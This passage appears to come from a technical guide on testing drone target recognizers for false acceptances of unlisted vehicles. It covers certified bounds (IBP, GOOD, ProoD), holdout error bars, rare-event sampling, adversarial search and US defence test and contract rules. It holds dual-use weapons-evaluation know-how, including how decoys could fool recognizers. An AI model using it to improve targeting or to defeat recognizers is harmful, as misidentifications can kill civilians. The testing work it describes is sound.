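upper = max(0, W₊ · upper inputs + W₋ · lower inputs + b)

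where W₊ and W₋ contain the positive and negative weights and b is the constant. Swapping the upper and lower inputs gives the smallest possible value.

In the two-neuron network, the procedure is:

1. Each pixel starts at 0.5 and may change by 0.1, so both ranges are 0.4 to 0.6.
2. Before the cut-off at zero, the first neuron is at most 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 and at least 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.3. Its output is therefore between 0 and 0.1.
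3. The second neuron has the same range by symmetry.
4. The output z is at most 20 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 − 3 = 1, so the score is at most 73%.

This bound certifies that no change within the budget can get the image accepted at a threshold of 0.80. It is too loose to prove the same at a threshold of 0.50, even though the true maximum is 27%. IBP's calculation allows both neurons to reach 0.1 together, which is impossible because one needs the left pixel to be brighter and the other needs the right. The looseness from such impossible combinations can add up over many layers, so IBP works best with shallow networks or networks trained to keep its bounds tight.

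### GOOD and ProoD

The 2020 paper by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced a training method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). GOOD trains a network to classify known images correctly while keeping the IBP bound on its confidence low around outside images. Some outside images contain known objects, so one version, GOOD-80, applies the bound only to the easiest 80% of each batch.

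The version that used the bound on every outside image had an AUROC of 99.7% before any attack when the known classes were house numbers and the unknowns were CIFAR-10 photographs. The search reduced this to 98.4% with a budget of 0.03, and the certificate proved that no attack within that budget could push it below 98.1%. When the known classes were digits and the unknowns were letters, the AUROC was 99.0% on clean images, but the certificate guaranteed only 3.3%. The budget in that test was much larger, at 0.3. Similar-looking classes may be equally hard to certify in a vehicle recognizer.

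The paper reported almost no loss of accuracy, but it compared GOOD with ordinary training on the same kind of shallow network. Both classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the deeper network in the later ProoD paper classified 95% correctly.

ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, avoids this cost by using two networks. A deep one classifies the image, and a small one, trained with IBP, estimates the probability d(x) that the image belongs to any known class. With K known classes, the combined probability of class k is

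p_k(x) = d(x) · c_k(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

where c_k(x) is the deep network's probability for that class. Even if an attack drives c_k(x) to 1, the confidence can't exceed 1/K + d(x) · (K − 1)/K. For example, if IBP proves that d(x) stays below 0.3 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37%. Only the small network needs a certificate.

Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ordinary ReLU networks rises far from the training data. The design also prevents this, because the small network's final weights are all negative. Under a mild condition, d(x) therefore goes to zero as an image moves outward, and the confidence approaches an even split.

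The table gives Meinke and colleagues' results with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, house numbers as the unknowns and a budget of 0.01. Accuracy is measured on known images, and a certified AUROC of 0% means there was no useful bound.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Training on unaltered outside images | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
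| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

GOOD-80 did best against the searches, but its true worst case could be anywhere between 43.4% and 76.8%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that GOOD is simply harder to attack. For ProoD, the worst case is known to within a percentage point, so better attacks could hardly change the result. Testers can use such a network to check their own search tools, because a search that leaves ProoD at 80% has missed most of the possible damage.

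ProoD also worked on larger photographs. Under attack, the recognizer of nine kinds of animal had seen its AUROC on cars fall to 1.8%. ProoD guaranteed at least 65.7%, with the same AUROC on clean images and slightly higher accuracy. A developer can also attach the small network to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier, but this lowered the guarantee for cars to 57.9%.

These guarantees are still weak for a weapon. An AUROC of 53% is barely better than chance, and when the known classes were the 100 in CIFAR-100, ProoD's best guarantee was 22.5%. Meinke and colleagues also report that no method at the time could usefully bound the false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Suppose the certificate limits the confidence on an unknown input to 37%, but 5% of known vehicles score below 30%. The threshold would then be 30%, and the certificate couldn't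 rule out acceptance. Raising the threshold to 40% would rule it out, but the recognizer would reject more real targets.

Researchers have continued to develop certificates, such as diffusion denoised smoothing in 2023, but new defences still appear without them. Stoica and colleagues' 2026 results for ROSS, for example, all come from searches. A buyer offered a newer certificate should ask what false-acceptance rate it guarantees at the threshold the fielded system will use.

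### What a certificate leaves out

GOOD and ProoD certify particular images against small changes. If testers certify 1,000 photographs of harvesters, they know that no pixel change within the budget can get any of them accepted. They still don't know whether the recognizer will accept the next photograph. Both papers report useful bounds for images from collections not used in training, but each new image needs its own calculation.

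Certifying more photographs won't cover every possible image. A budget of 0.01 covers a range of 0.02 for each pixel, so covering one pixel from black to white takes 50 ranges. Two pixels take 2,500 combinations, and an image of 10,000 pixels takes 50^10,000. Even moving the same harvester sideways by one pixel can take the image outside the certified range.

In principle, testers could instead calculate bounds over ranges of scene settings, such as all headings between 30 and 31 degrees, by passing those ranges through both the simulator and the recognizer. The bounds would probably be very loose, because rendering adds many steps to the calculation. They would also apply only to the simulated harvester, so testers would still have to measure a real one.

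The certificate also doesn't establish what the image shows. If a listed launcher is parked behind the harvester, proving that the recognizer will always reject the image also proves that it will miss the launcher.

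## What worst-case results and holdout scores each tell a buyer

A buyer can use a holdout sample to estimate how often a recognizer will accept an unlisted vehicle in service, if the vehicles in the sample resemble the ones the sensor will observe. Neither a search nor a certificate can give that estimate.

### A rate with an error bar

The invented recognizer accepted 30 of 1,000 holdout images. If those images are independent random draws from the unlisted vehicles it will encounter, the 95% confidence interval for its true false-acceptance rate is 2.0% to 4.3%. On a drone that passes 400 unlisted vehicles a day, the recognizer would accept about 12 of them, or between 8 and 17 after allowing for sampling error. A commander can use that estimate to work out how many analysts the unit needs to check them.

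The score is also easy to reproduce. Another laboratory with the same images, recognizer and threshold should count the same 30 acceptances, regardless of how skilled its staff are at attacking neural networks.

Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, give a more general guarantee, known as Hoeffding's inequality. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured rate differs from the true one by no more than

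√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of test images. For 1,000 images and δ = 5%, the limit is 4.3 percentage points. It is looser than the interval above because it holds for any true rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. Both calculations require independent draws, and a holdout sample of vehicles rarely consists of them.

### Fifty pictures of the same crane

The 1,000 images show only 20 vehicle types, with 50 images of each. If 25 of the accepted images show a mobile crane and the other five show a concrete pump, the recognizer accepts half the crane images, a tenth of the pump images and nothing else. If testers treat each type, rather than each image, as one independent sample, the standard error of the 3% average rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, and a rough confidence interval runs from zero to about 8%. Testing another thousand images of the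 same 20 types would hardly narrow that interval.

A recognizer that rejects all 20 randomly chosen unlisted types in a test could still wrongly accept about one in seven of all unlisted types. If it accepts a share f of all unlisted types, the chance that a random 20 include none of those is (1 − f)²⁰, which is 5% when f is 14%. To lower that 14% limit to 1% at the same 5% chance, testers would need about 300 types with no failures.

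Urrea-Castaño and colleagues point out that a detector's score on a single dataset can vary significantly with how researchers divide the data. Their procedure repeats training and testing on different parts of the data. It divides the known classes image by image but keeps all the images of an unknown class together, so that a detector never trains on a class that later serves as an unknown in testing. Testers can apply the same idea to error bars by resampling whole vehicle types instead of single images.

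The mix of types matters as much as their number. In its advice to US defence evaluators, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) explains that a larger sample reduces random fluctuation, whereas a more diverse one reduces bias. It also warns that the bias from misjudging what the sensor will meet is difficult to quantify. One of its suggestions is to report performance on subsets of the test data, which lets a buyer recalculate the rate for a particular mission:

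mission rate = Σ (share of type t in the area) × (acceptance rate for type t)

Near a port where cranes make up 20% of the unlisted vehicles and concrete pumps 5%, the rate would be 0.20 × 50% + 0.05 × 10%, or 10.5%. In a farming district with neither, the estimate would be zero. The estimates differ even though the recognizer and threshold are the same, so a buyer should ask for each type's score as well as the average.

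### Why a search gives no rate

Suppose testers start with 1,000 images of harvesters that the recognizer rejects, and a search within a budget of 8/255 gets 900 of them accepted. The 90% result is the share of starting images that have at least one accepted image nearby, not the chance that the recognizer will accept the next harvester.

Worst-case results and holdout scores can be very far apart. For the simple linear recognizer whose score for a tractor rose from 27% to 88%, random pixel changes of the same size would have less than a one in 10²⁴⁰ chance of raising that score above even 50%. Ordinary sensor noise would never produce the image the search found, but someone with access to the digital image could produce it at once.

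Searches over scenes have a milder form of the same problem, because an optimizer keeps returning to the weaknesses it finds. To convert the results into a failure rate, testers need to know how often each scene would occur in the sensor's actual use.

### Testing hard scenes more often than they occur

The simplest way to estimate a rare failure rate is to render random scenes and count the failures, but this takes many renderings. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), measuring a failure rate of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples, or about a million renderings for a rate of one in 10,000.

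Importance sampling needs fewer. Testers deliberately choose hard scenes more often than they would occur, then reduce the weight of each result to compensate:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

Here p is the probability of scene xᵢ in the field, q is its probability in the test, and cᵢ is 1 if the recognizer accepts the scene and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one harvester scene in 1,000 is hard, with the unloading pipe folded flat and the vehicle seen from the side. The recognizer accepts half of these and none of the others, so it wrongly accepts one scene in 2,000. Testers who use 1,000 random renderings have a 61% chance of seeing no errors. If they instead make half the renderings hard ones, they see about 250 acceptances. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, which matches the true rate.

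The method is much less reliable if the testers have misjudged which scenes are hard. An acceptance among the supposedly easy scenes has a weight of about 2, as much as 1,000 acceptances among the hard ones. If acceptances among the easy scenes are rare, most tests will miss them and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional test will find one and give an estimate several times too high.

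Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a way to locate the hard cases for systems that hardly ever fail. They tested two kinds of simulated agent, one that drove a car around a track and one that kept a humanoid body standing. The finished agents provided too few failures to learn from, but earlier versions had failed often during training. The researchers used those failures to train a network that predicts f(x), the probability that a run starting from condition x will fail. They then estimated the failure rate as follows:

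1. Draw a starting condition at random from the normal range.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the agent. If it fails, count the failure as 1/√f(x) instead of 1.
4. Average the counts over all the runs, and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large number of random starting conditions.

If f is accurate, the square root of f gives the least variable estimate when the outcome of a run is partly random. An inaccurate f makes the estimate more variable but doesn't bias it, provided that f never gets too close to zero.

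| Task | Agent | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median runs) | driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure (median runs) | humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guidance reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the median driving agent and 3,100 for the median humanoid agent. It reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs, while a search can stop at the first failure.

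Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, even over more runs than the agent's whole training had used, so the test could not rank those 36. The guided estimates soon eliminated the weak versions and led to the choice of a version more than three times as reliable. Two vendors' recognizers that both make no errors on a holdout sample could differ in reliability by as much.

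The approach works only if earlier versions of the recognizer failed in ways similar to the final version. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates the risk of failure in some conditions, a test of limited size will often underestimate the overall risk. A vendor would also have to hand over the old versions or the training records.

The bigger obstacle for a vehicle recognizer is estimating p, the probability of each kind of scene. Uesato and colleagues defined the range of starting conditions themselves, but nobody can do that for the vehicles in a foreign province. If folded pipes occur in one scene in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the true error rate in the harvester example is ten times the estimate, and the test would not reveal the difference.

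### Climbing toward the threshold

Uesato and colleagues' agents either failed or didn't, whereas a recognizer's score shows how close it came to failing. Multilevel splitting uses these near misses. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. For false acceptances, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random from a stated distribution and calculate their acceptance scores.
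2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random changes, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. (A further rule keeps the copies in proportion to the original distribution.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a higher level each time, until at least 10% of the copies reach the threshold τ.
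6. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

If each of five rounds keeps 10% of the copies, and 40% of the copies then reach τ, the estimated rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. Testers can also inspect the copies that reach τ as examples of the error.

If no input can reach τ, the procedure would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen floor and report zero. They tried this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Researchers had written 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and formal proofs had shown that it could violate 172 of them. Ten billion random inputs produced no violations of eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172 and correctly reported zero for the rest. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

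Those 3 seconds are possible because the network is tiny. With the settings Webb and colleagues used, each level takes about ten million runs of the network. A radar simulator that needs one second per image would take almost four months to produce that many images, so splitting suits small changes to a finished image better than newly simulated scenes. Webb and colleagues also say their method may not be appropriate against an effective adversary, who can use even a very improbable input.

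Engineers in other fields are still improving both methods. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator for the reliability* (2026) estimates how often a slope of soil would collapse. In 1,000 random simulations, one slope failed, giving an interval of 0.18 to 5.6 failures per 1,000. With only 300 simulations, importance sampling narrowed the interval to 0.65 to 1.2. Extrapolating from a standard curve fitted to the random results gave 2.4 per 1,000, above that range. A buyer should be wary of a vendor who extrapolates from ordinary acceptance scores to rare ones.

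The slope study also used importance sampling with another method of calculating stability, which gave 0.11 failures per 1,000, with an interval of 0.073 to 0.15. The change of method altered the estimate eightfold, and the same could happen with two radar simulators. The two intervals are far from overlapping because each covers only the random variation in its own simulations.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling, and reports that too few samples at each level can make the estimate substantially wrong. According to *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026), specialized methods can still need too much computation when the simulator is slow to run and the problem has many variables. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives a deliberately cautious estimate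 for cases where p, the distribution of perturbations, is unknown. This may be the most useful direction for a vehicle recognizer.

### Between the average and the worst case

An average can conceal a rare disaster, and a maximum may depend on a single input that nobody will ever meet. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), define a scale between the two. Applied to acceptance scores, their formula is

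(average of S(x)^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the highest scores dominate, and in the limit it becomes the maximum.

Suppose a harvester scores 0.95 from one view in 1,000 and 0.10 from all the others. The measure is 0.10 at q = 1, 0.48 at q = 10 and 0.89 at q = 100. If only one view in a million scores 0.95, the average and the maximum hardly change, but the value at q = 10 falls to 0.24. An intermediate q therefore reflects how common the bad views are without letting the good ones hide them.

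Rice and colleagues measured the loss of three networks on CIFAR-10 images of known classes, perturbed with a budget of 0.03. Loss penalizes wrong or low-confidence answers, so lower is better.

| Training | Average (q = 1) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
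| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network has the worst average, but it overtakes the ordinary network by q = 10 and the noise-trained one by q = 100. A buyer could therefore prefer it without believing anyone will ever find the worst perturbation.

Random sampling can underestimate these values because it seldom hits the bad cases. With 500 random perturbations per image, the estimate for the ordinary network at q = 100 was 1.153 instead of 2.718. Rice and colleagues used a sampler that moves gradually toward perturbations with a high loss.

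*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) also seeks a balance between average and worst-case performance. Because q has no operational meaning, it is hard to see how a requirements office would choose between 10 and 100. Reporting the highest score together with the share of views in which a vehicle's score reaches τ would give a buyer much of the same information in a form that a commander can understand.

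### Whether the two measures rank models alike

In Rice and colleagues' table, the adversarially trained network ranks at opposite ends on average-case and worst-case performance. *RODEO* (2025) reports a similar reversal among detectors of unfamiliar images. A detector called EXOE scored 86.5% on clean images and 0.3% under attack, while the paper's own method scored 83.7% and 63.5%.

The worst-case and holdout rankings sometimes agree. ProoD, for example, had both the best AUROC on clean images and the best certificate. A detector can therefore perform well in the worst case without scoring lower on the holdout sample, but buyers can't infer one result from the other.

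The ranking of detectors can change when the attack changes. Stoica and colleagues attacked unknown images to test two detectors called PRO-GEN and fDBD. PRO-GEN had the higher AUROC at a budget of 2/255 (73.0% against 69.5%) but the lower one at 8/255 (10.5% against 17.9%). Changing the type of search can matter even more than changing the budget. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested ten strong detectors in several ways and found no clear winner. Three of them, including GOOD, had been trained to resist small pixel changes but were significantly vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating and shifting the image.

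All these experiments used everyday photographs or digits. They show that a buyer has to choose a search set before asking which recognizer is more robust, but they don't establish how often the two measures would disagree for radar.

### Choosing between two recognizers

Suppose a buyer has two offers. Recognizer A accepts 3% of the holdout unknowns, and 90% of the unknowns that testers have altered by adversarial search. Recognizer B accepts 5% and 15%. Let d be the share of unknown objects in the field that somebody has built to deceive the recognizer. The total rates of false acceptance are

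A: 0.03 × (1 − d) + 0.90 × d

B: 0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.15 × d

They are equal when 0.02 × (1 − d) = 0.75 × d. This gives d = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%, which is one deceptive object for every 37 or 38 ordinary ones.

| Share built to deceive | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 2.6% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 8.0% |

The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which favour B. Under these assumptions, B looks like the safer choice because its rate barely changes, while A's can become very bad.

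The break-even share assumes that an enemy's objects fool the recognizers as often as the testers' search did. Paint and plywood are cruder than pixel changes, so the real success rates may be lower. If they were a third as high, at 30% for A and 5% for B, the break-even share would rise to 7.4%. B's 15% may also be low because the search was weak. If a better search raised it to 60%, the break-even share would be 6.3%, and at 90%, B would have no advantage over A.

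The calculation also treats every false acceptance as equally bad. In a weapon, accepting an ordinary tractor may kill a farmer, while accepting a decoy may only waste a missile. If the buyer considers the first error ten times as serious as the second, B becomes the better choice only when more than 21% of unknown objects are deceptive. In an early-warning system, accepting a deceptive object might be the more serious error, and the break-even share would then fall below 2.6%.

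The holdout scores also have sampling error. If each score comes from 1,000 independent images, the gap between 3% and 5% could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the break-even share anywhere from 0.4% to 4.7%. With only 20 vehicle types, the uncertainty is wider, and A might not be better on ordinary vehicles. Both thresholds must also be set to accept the same share of real targets, or one vendor can look better by rejecting more of everything.

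Finally, d, the share of unknowns that are deceptive, may depend on which recognizer the buyer chooses. An enemy who learns that 90% of decoys fool A has a reason to build more of them. If deceptive objects made up 5% of unknowns for A but only 1% for B, A would wrongly accept 7.4% of unknowns and B 5.1%, even though A has the lower rate when both face 1%.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reproduce a similar comparison from another paper. It covers ordinary classification errors in three networks, one undefended and two with different defences. The more robust of the two defended networks was the best choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended network was never the best choice, however often attackers were present, even though it was more accurate than the first on ordinary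 images and more robust than the undefended network. The attack ran for only ten steps, so a longer search might have changed these results.

### The case against worst-case probing

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on adversarial perturbations defends against attackers who don't exist. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found none. Papers often use the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

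In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes that an ordinary image will be misclassified. A defence that increases ordinary errors makes this easier. An enemy who wants its opponent to waste missiles could park unmodified farm machines in a field and see which ones draw fire. Recognizer B is easier to fool this way than recognizer A, because B accepts 5% of ordinary unknowns and A accepts only 3%.

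The argument is strong against pixel budgets but weaker against searches over vehicles, poses and decoys. Gilmer and colleagues' own experiments support searching more widely. They tested a well-known defended network for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its pixel budget. When they changed only the background, the network failed on every image. Drawing a line across the image at random also fooled it, usually within about six tries. Testing only small pixel changes would have missed both problems.

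A more practical objection is that a worst-case test can't help a buyer choose if every recognizer fails it. In Stoica and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the seven detectors without ROSS all accepted at least 99.5% of attacked unknowns at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 2/255, the same detectors accepted between 62% and 94%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting performance against perturbation size, which avoids having to pick one budget in advance. A buyer can then see how large a change each recognizer tolerates before it falls below the required standard.

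Worst-case scores also depend on the tester. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) measured how often detectors missed images of known classes that an attack had altered. At the threshold that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, one detector missed 99.5% of the images altered by projected gradient descent, 70.1% of those altered by the single-step fast gradient sign method and 44.3% of those altered by a third attack. A vendor could report whichever figure suited it. Having one team test every vendor's recognizer for the same amount of time would make the results more comparable, but the team may still know one type of recognizer better than another. Because of this weakness, which holdout scores don't have, small differences in search results are a poor basis for ranking close competitors.

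### The case for it

A holdout score measures performance on encounters like those in the sample, and an opponent has good reason to create different ones. Gilmer and colleagues note that it matters a great deal whether the attacker or the defender acts first. If attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them. But a fielded recognizer may stay unchanged for months, which gives the enemy time to adapt to it. Even a crew that can't query the recognizer thousands of times can set out 20 decoys, see which ones get hit, and build more of that kind.

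The errors are also repeatable. Two drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake about a harvester, whereas two human analysts may make different ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of their paper and argues that the number of inputs that cause errors is usually irrelevant to security. He thinks it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models.

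A common safeguard requires two drones to agree before anyone fires, but it protects less when both make the same errors. Suppose each drone wrongly accepts a harvester as a target on one pass in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one pass in a million. If they run the same recognizer and see the harvester from the same side, both could be wrong on close to one pass in 1,000. The holdout score is the same in either case. A search can reveal which angle causes the error, so that the rule can require the second drone to look from another side.

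Even without an enemy, nobody can draw a representative sample of unknown classes. Testers tend to photograph the vehicles they can borrow, and they cannot list the machines that people will build or modify over the next ten years. A search also misses some inputs, but it can start from inputs that the recognizer has trouble classifying, whereas a holdout sample contains only what the testers thought to include. MIT Lincoln Laboratory encourages worst-case tests even where deliberate manipulation is unlikely, because they may expose weaknesses that random tests miss. It advises evaluators to report both average and worst-case results.

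## Fitting worst-case search into an acquisition programme

US defence rules require testers to withhold some test data from the developer, to include unfamiliar inputs in that data, and to check whether an enemy can deceive an AI system. The main manual does not explicitly require anyone to search for unlisted objects that a recognizer accepts. A programme manager who wants such a search has to write it into the contract and the test plan.

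### Binding rules

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most recognizers do. The department has since renamed itself the Department of War, and the list of manuals on its website, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included this one in July 2026, with no changes.

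The manual separates two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share the test dataset, so that both evaluate the model the same way. The government keeps the independent test dataset, which has no images in common with the training data. This dataset must include both inputs like those in training and out-of-distribution samples, which makes it similar to a holdout sample of unknowns.

However, the stated purpose of the out-of-distribution samples is to show robustness to changing operational and environmental conditions. Pictures of a listed tank in snow would serve that purpose if the training images showed no snow. A programme could therefore probably comply without testing any unlisted object, such as a combine harvester.

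Live fire testing traditionally means shooting at a vehicle to see whether it survives, or firing a weapon to see what it destroys. For AI systems, the manual requires these tests to include evasion, which it defines as a deliberate attempt to deceive the system or make its results inaccurate. The requirement therefore covers only some false acceptances. It applies when the recognizer accepts a decoy as a missile launcher, but not when it accepts an ordinary harvester, whose driver isn't trying to deceive anyone.

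Test plans must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but none of these describes the worst case. Precision is the share of accepted objects that belong to the class, so it reflects false acceptances, but it also depends heavily on the mix of vehicles. If a recognizer correctly accepts 95 of 100 listed vehicles and wrongly accepts 30 of 1,000 unlisted ones, its precision is 76%. With 10,000 unlisted vehicles and the same error rates, its precision is 24%.

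### Advice from the guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer to recommending worst-case search. It states that systems using machine learning will typically need separate tests of average and worst-case performance, but programmes don't have to follow its advice.

Under a traditional test plan, testers measure performance at selected points and assume that it changes smoothly between them. If they photograph a harvester every 30 degrees, for example, they assume that the recognizer will respond to a view at 45 degrees much as it did at 30 and 60. This assumption often fails for machine learning models, so the guidebook suggests "search-based adversarial testing", in which the result of each test determines the next one. It notes that the available tools require an accredited simulator,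 meaning one that officials have approved for that use.

When the government can't query the model separately from the rest of the system, the guidebook advises testers to design tests for the typical failures of machine learning, including poor worst-case performance, and to consider using simulation for red teaming.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends automated searches for places where a system's behaviour changes sharply, which testers can then examine in the real world. It also recommends red teams after fielding, because many serious failures are too rare to appear in earlier tests. It warns that adversarial tests would be less useful if their assumptions about the enemy's behaviour are wrong.

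Neither guidebook's advice on search specifically addresses unlisted objects, and a test team could follow it by looking only for missed tanks. But the same methods work for false acceptances, so a programme manager can cite the guidebooks to support the method and the manual to support testing unfamiliar inputs.

The AI guidebook's chapter on requirements describes a process that the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

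### Buying access

Testers can't run a white-box search if the vendor withholds the model's weights. The Department of Defense manual makes the programme manager responsible for ensuring that the test team can use the relevant training data and trained models. It also directs testers to help shape contract terms on access to the model's architecture, weights and training methods.

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that standard contract clauses on "data" may not cover the training images, and that clauses on "software" may not cover the trained model. Vendors may also regard the images and the model as trade secrets. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of sharing, so that the government can compare the price of access with the cost of testing without it.

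Testers can estimate the computing time. A search of 100 steps on each of the 970 rejected holdout images requires 97,000 gradients. If one gradient takes as long as three queries and the computer handles 100 queries a second, the white-box search takes about 50 minutes. Estimating each gradient from 200 queries instead would take 54 hours. If the vendor supplies only a sealed unit that handles two queries a second, this query-based search would take 112 days, and its gradients would still be rougher than those of the white-box search.

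For a vehicle recognizer, the contract should cover:

- the complete recognizer, including its noise filters and rejection code, with acceptance scores visible
- the model's weights or, failing that, unlimited queries on government computers
- the training images, including any outside objects used to teach rejection
- earlier versions saved during training, which can help testers predict where the final version will fail
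- every update, in a form that testers can examine before it reaches the field

The government should negotiate these terms before it chooses a vendor. Afterwards, the vendor can charge much more for them.

### From the first model to the field

Consider a programme that is buying the ten-class recognizer for a drone. The government has sensor images of 60 unlisted vehicle types. It could proceed as follows:

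1. Divide the images by vehicle type. Give 20 types to the developer to teach rejection, put 20 in the shared test dataset and seal the remaining 20 in the independent one.
2. Settle what each known class includes, which errors would do the most harm and which scenes the search may cover.
3. Run short searches on early versions, while the developer can still change the design cheaply.
4. Run a full search before the decision on low-rate production, with a red team choosing objects and an optimizer varying the scenes. Check the accepted inputs and group them into failure modes.
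5. Measure examples of each failure mode on a test range, along with some objects that the simulator predicted the recognizer would reject.
6. Let the developer repair the failures, then search again.
7. In operational testing, have ordinary military operators use the drone around vehicles from the sealed types and around decoys built by people who haven't worked with the developer.
8. Decide whether to field the recognizer, and with what restrictions.

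Most of the search belongs in developmental testing, because a simulator can produce thousands of scenes for the cost of one flight and the developer still has time to fix the recognizer. In operational testing, testers can find out things that a computer search can't show, such as whether an operator notices that an object labelled as a launcher is actually a crane.

The sealed vehicles also test the search. If the recognizer accepts several of them in ways the earlier search never found, the search probably covered the wrong objects or scenes.

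Some failures may remain at step 8. If the recognizer still accepts cranes, a commander could allow its use in farmland but require an analyst to confirm every target near a port. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. Otherwise, people who have already spent the money may accept whatever failures the tests found.

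### Retesting after an update

The Department of Defense manual requires programmes to set criteria for new tests after fielding and to monitor changes in the system and its surroundings. It also directs testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for other hardware. Compression often means rounding the model's weights so that the model can run on a small processor. A harvester that scored 0.79 before rounding might score 0.81 afterwards and pass a threshold of 0.80.

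The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. A reasonable minimum would be:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Compare all stored scores with the new threshold |
| Compressed model or new processor | Rerun the stored images and search briefly around the rejected ones with the highest scores |
| Retrained model | Rerun old failures and the holdout sample, then run a full new search |
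| New sensor or image processing | Do the same as for a retrained model, and repeat the range measurements |
| New region or mission | Recalculate rates for the local vehicles and have a red team look for new ones |

Rerunning old failures takes little effort and shows whether an update has undone a repair. It can't reveal a new weakness, because those images came from a search on an older model. A retrained recognizer might reject every harvester from the old search and start accepting timber trucks. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook similarly says that retests of systems that keep learning in use need to cover worst-case as well as average performance.

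### What the test report should record

The report should show a buyer how hard the testers searched and what they left out. For the invented recognizer, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recognizer | Version 4.2 as installed on the drone, threshold 0.80, accepts 95% of listed vehicles |
| Search set | 40 machine types, all headings, 1 to 5 km, dry ground, no snow or netting |
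| Access | Weights and scores for the optimizer, labels only for the red team |
| Effort | 400,000 renderings and four people for two weeks, including failed runs |
| Check on the search | Found nine of ten planted weaknesses |
| Validity checks | Of 500 accepted images, 30 showed a listed vehicle, 45 were physically impossible and 425 passed |
| Failure modes | Three, of which two recurred on the range and one awaits measurement |
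| Holdout score | 3% of 1,000 images, with all errors from two of 20 vehicle types |

The entry for the search set also shows the next tester where to look, since nobody has yet tried snow or netting.

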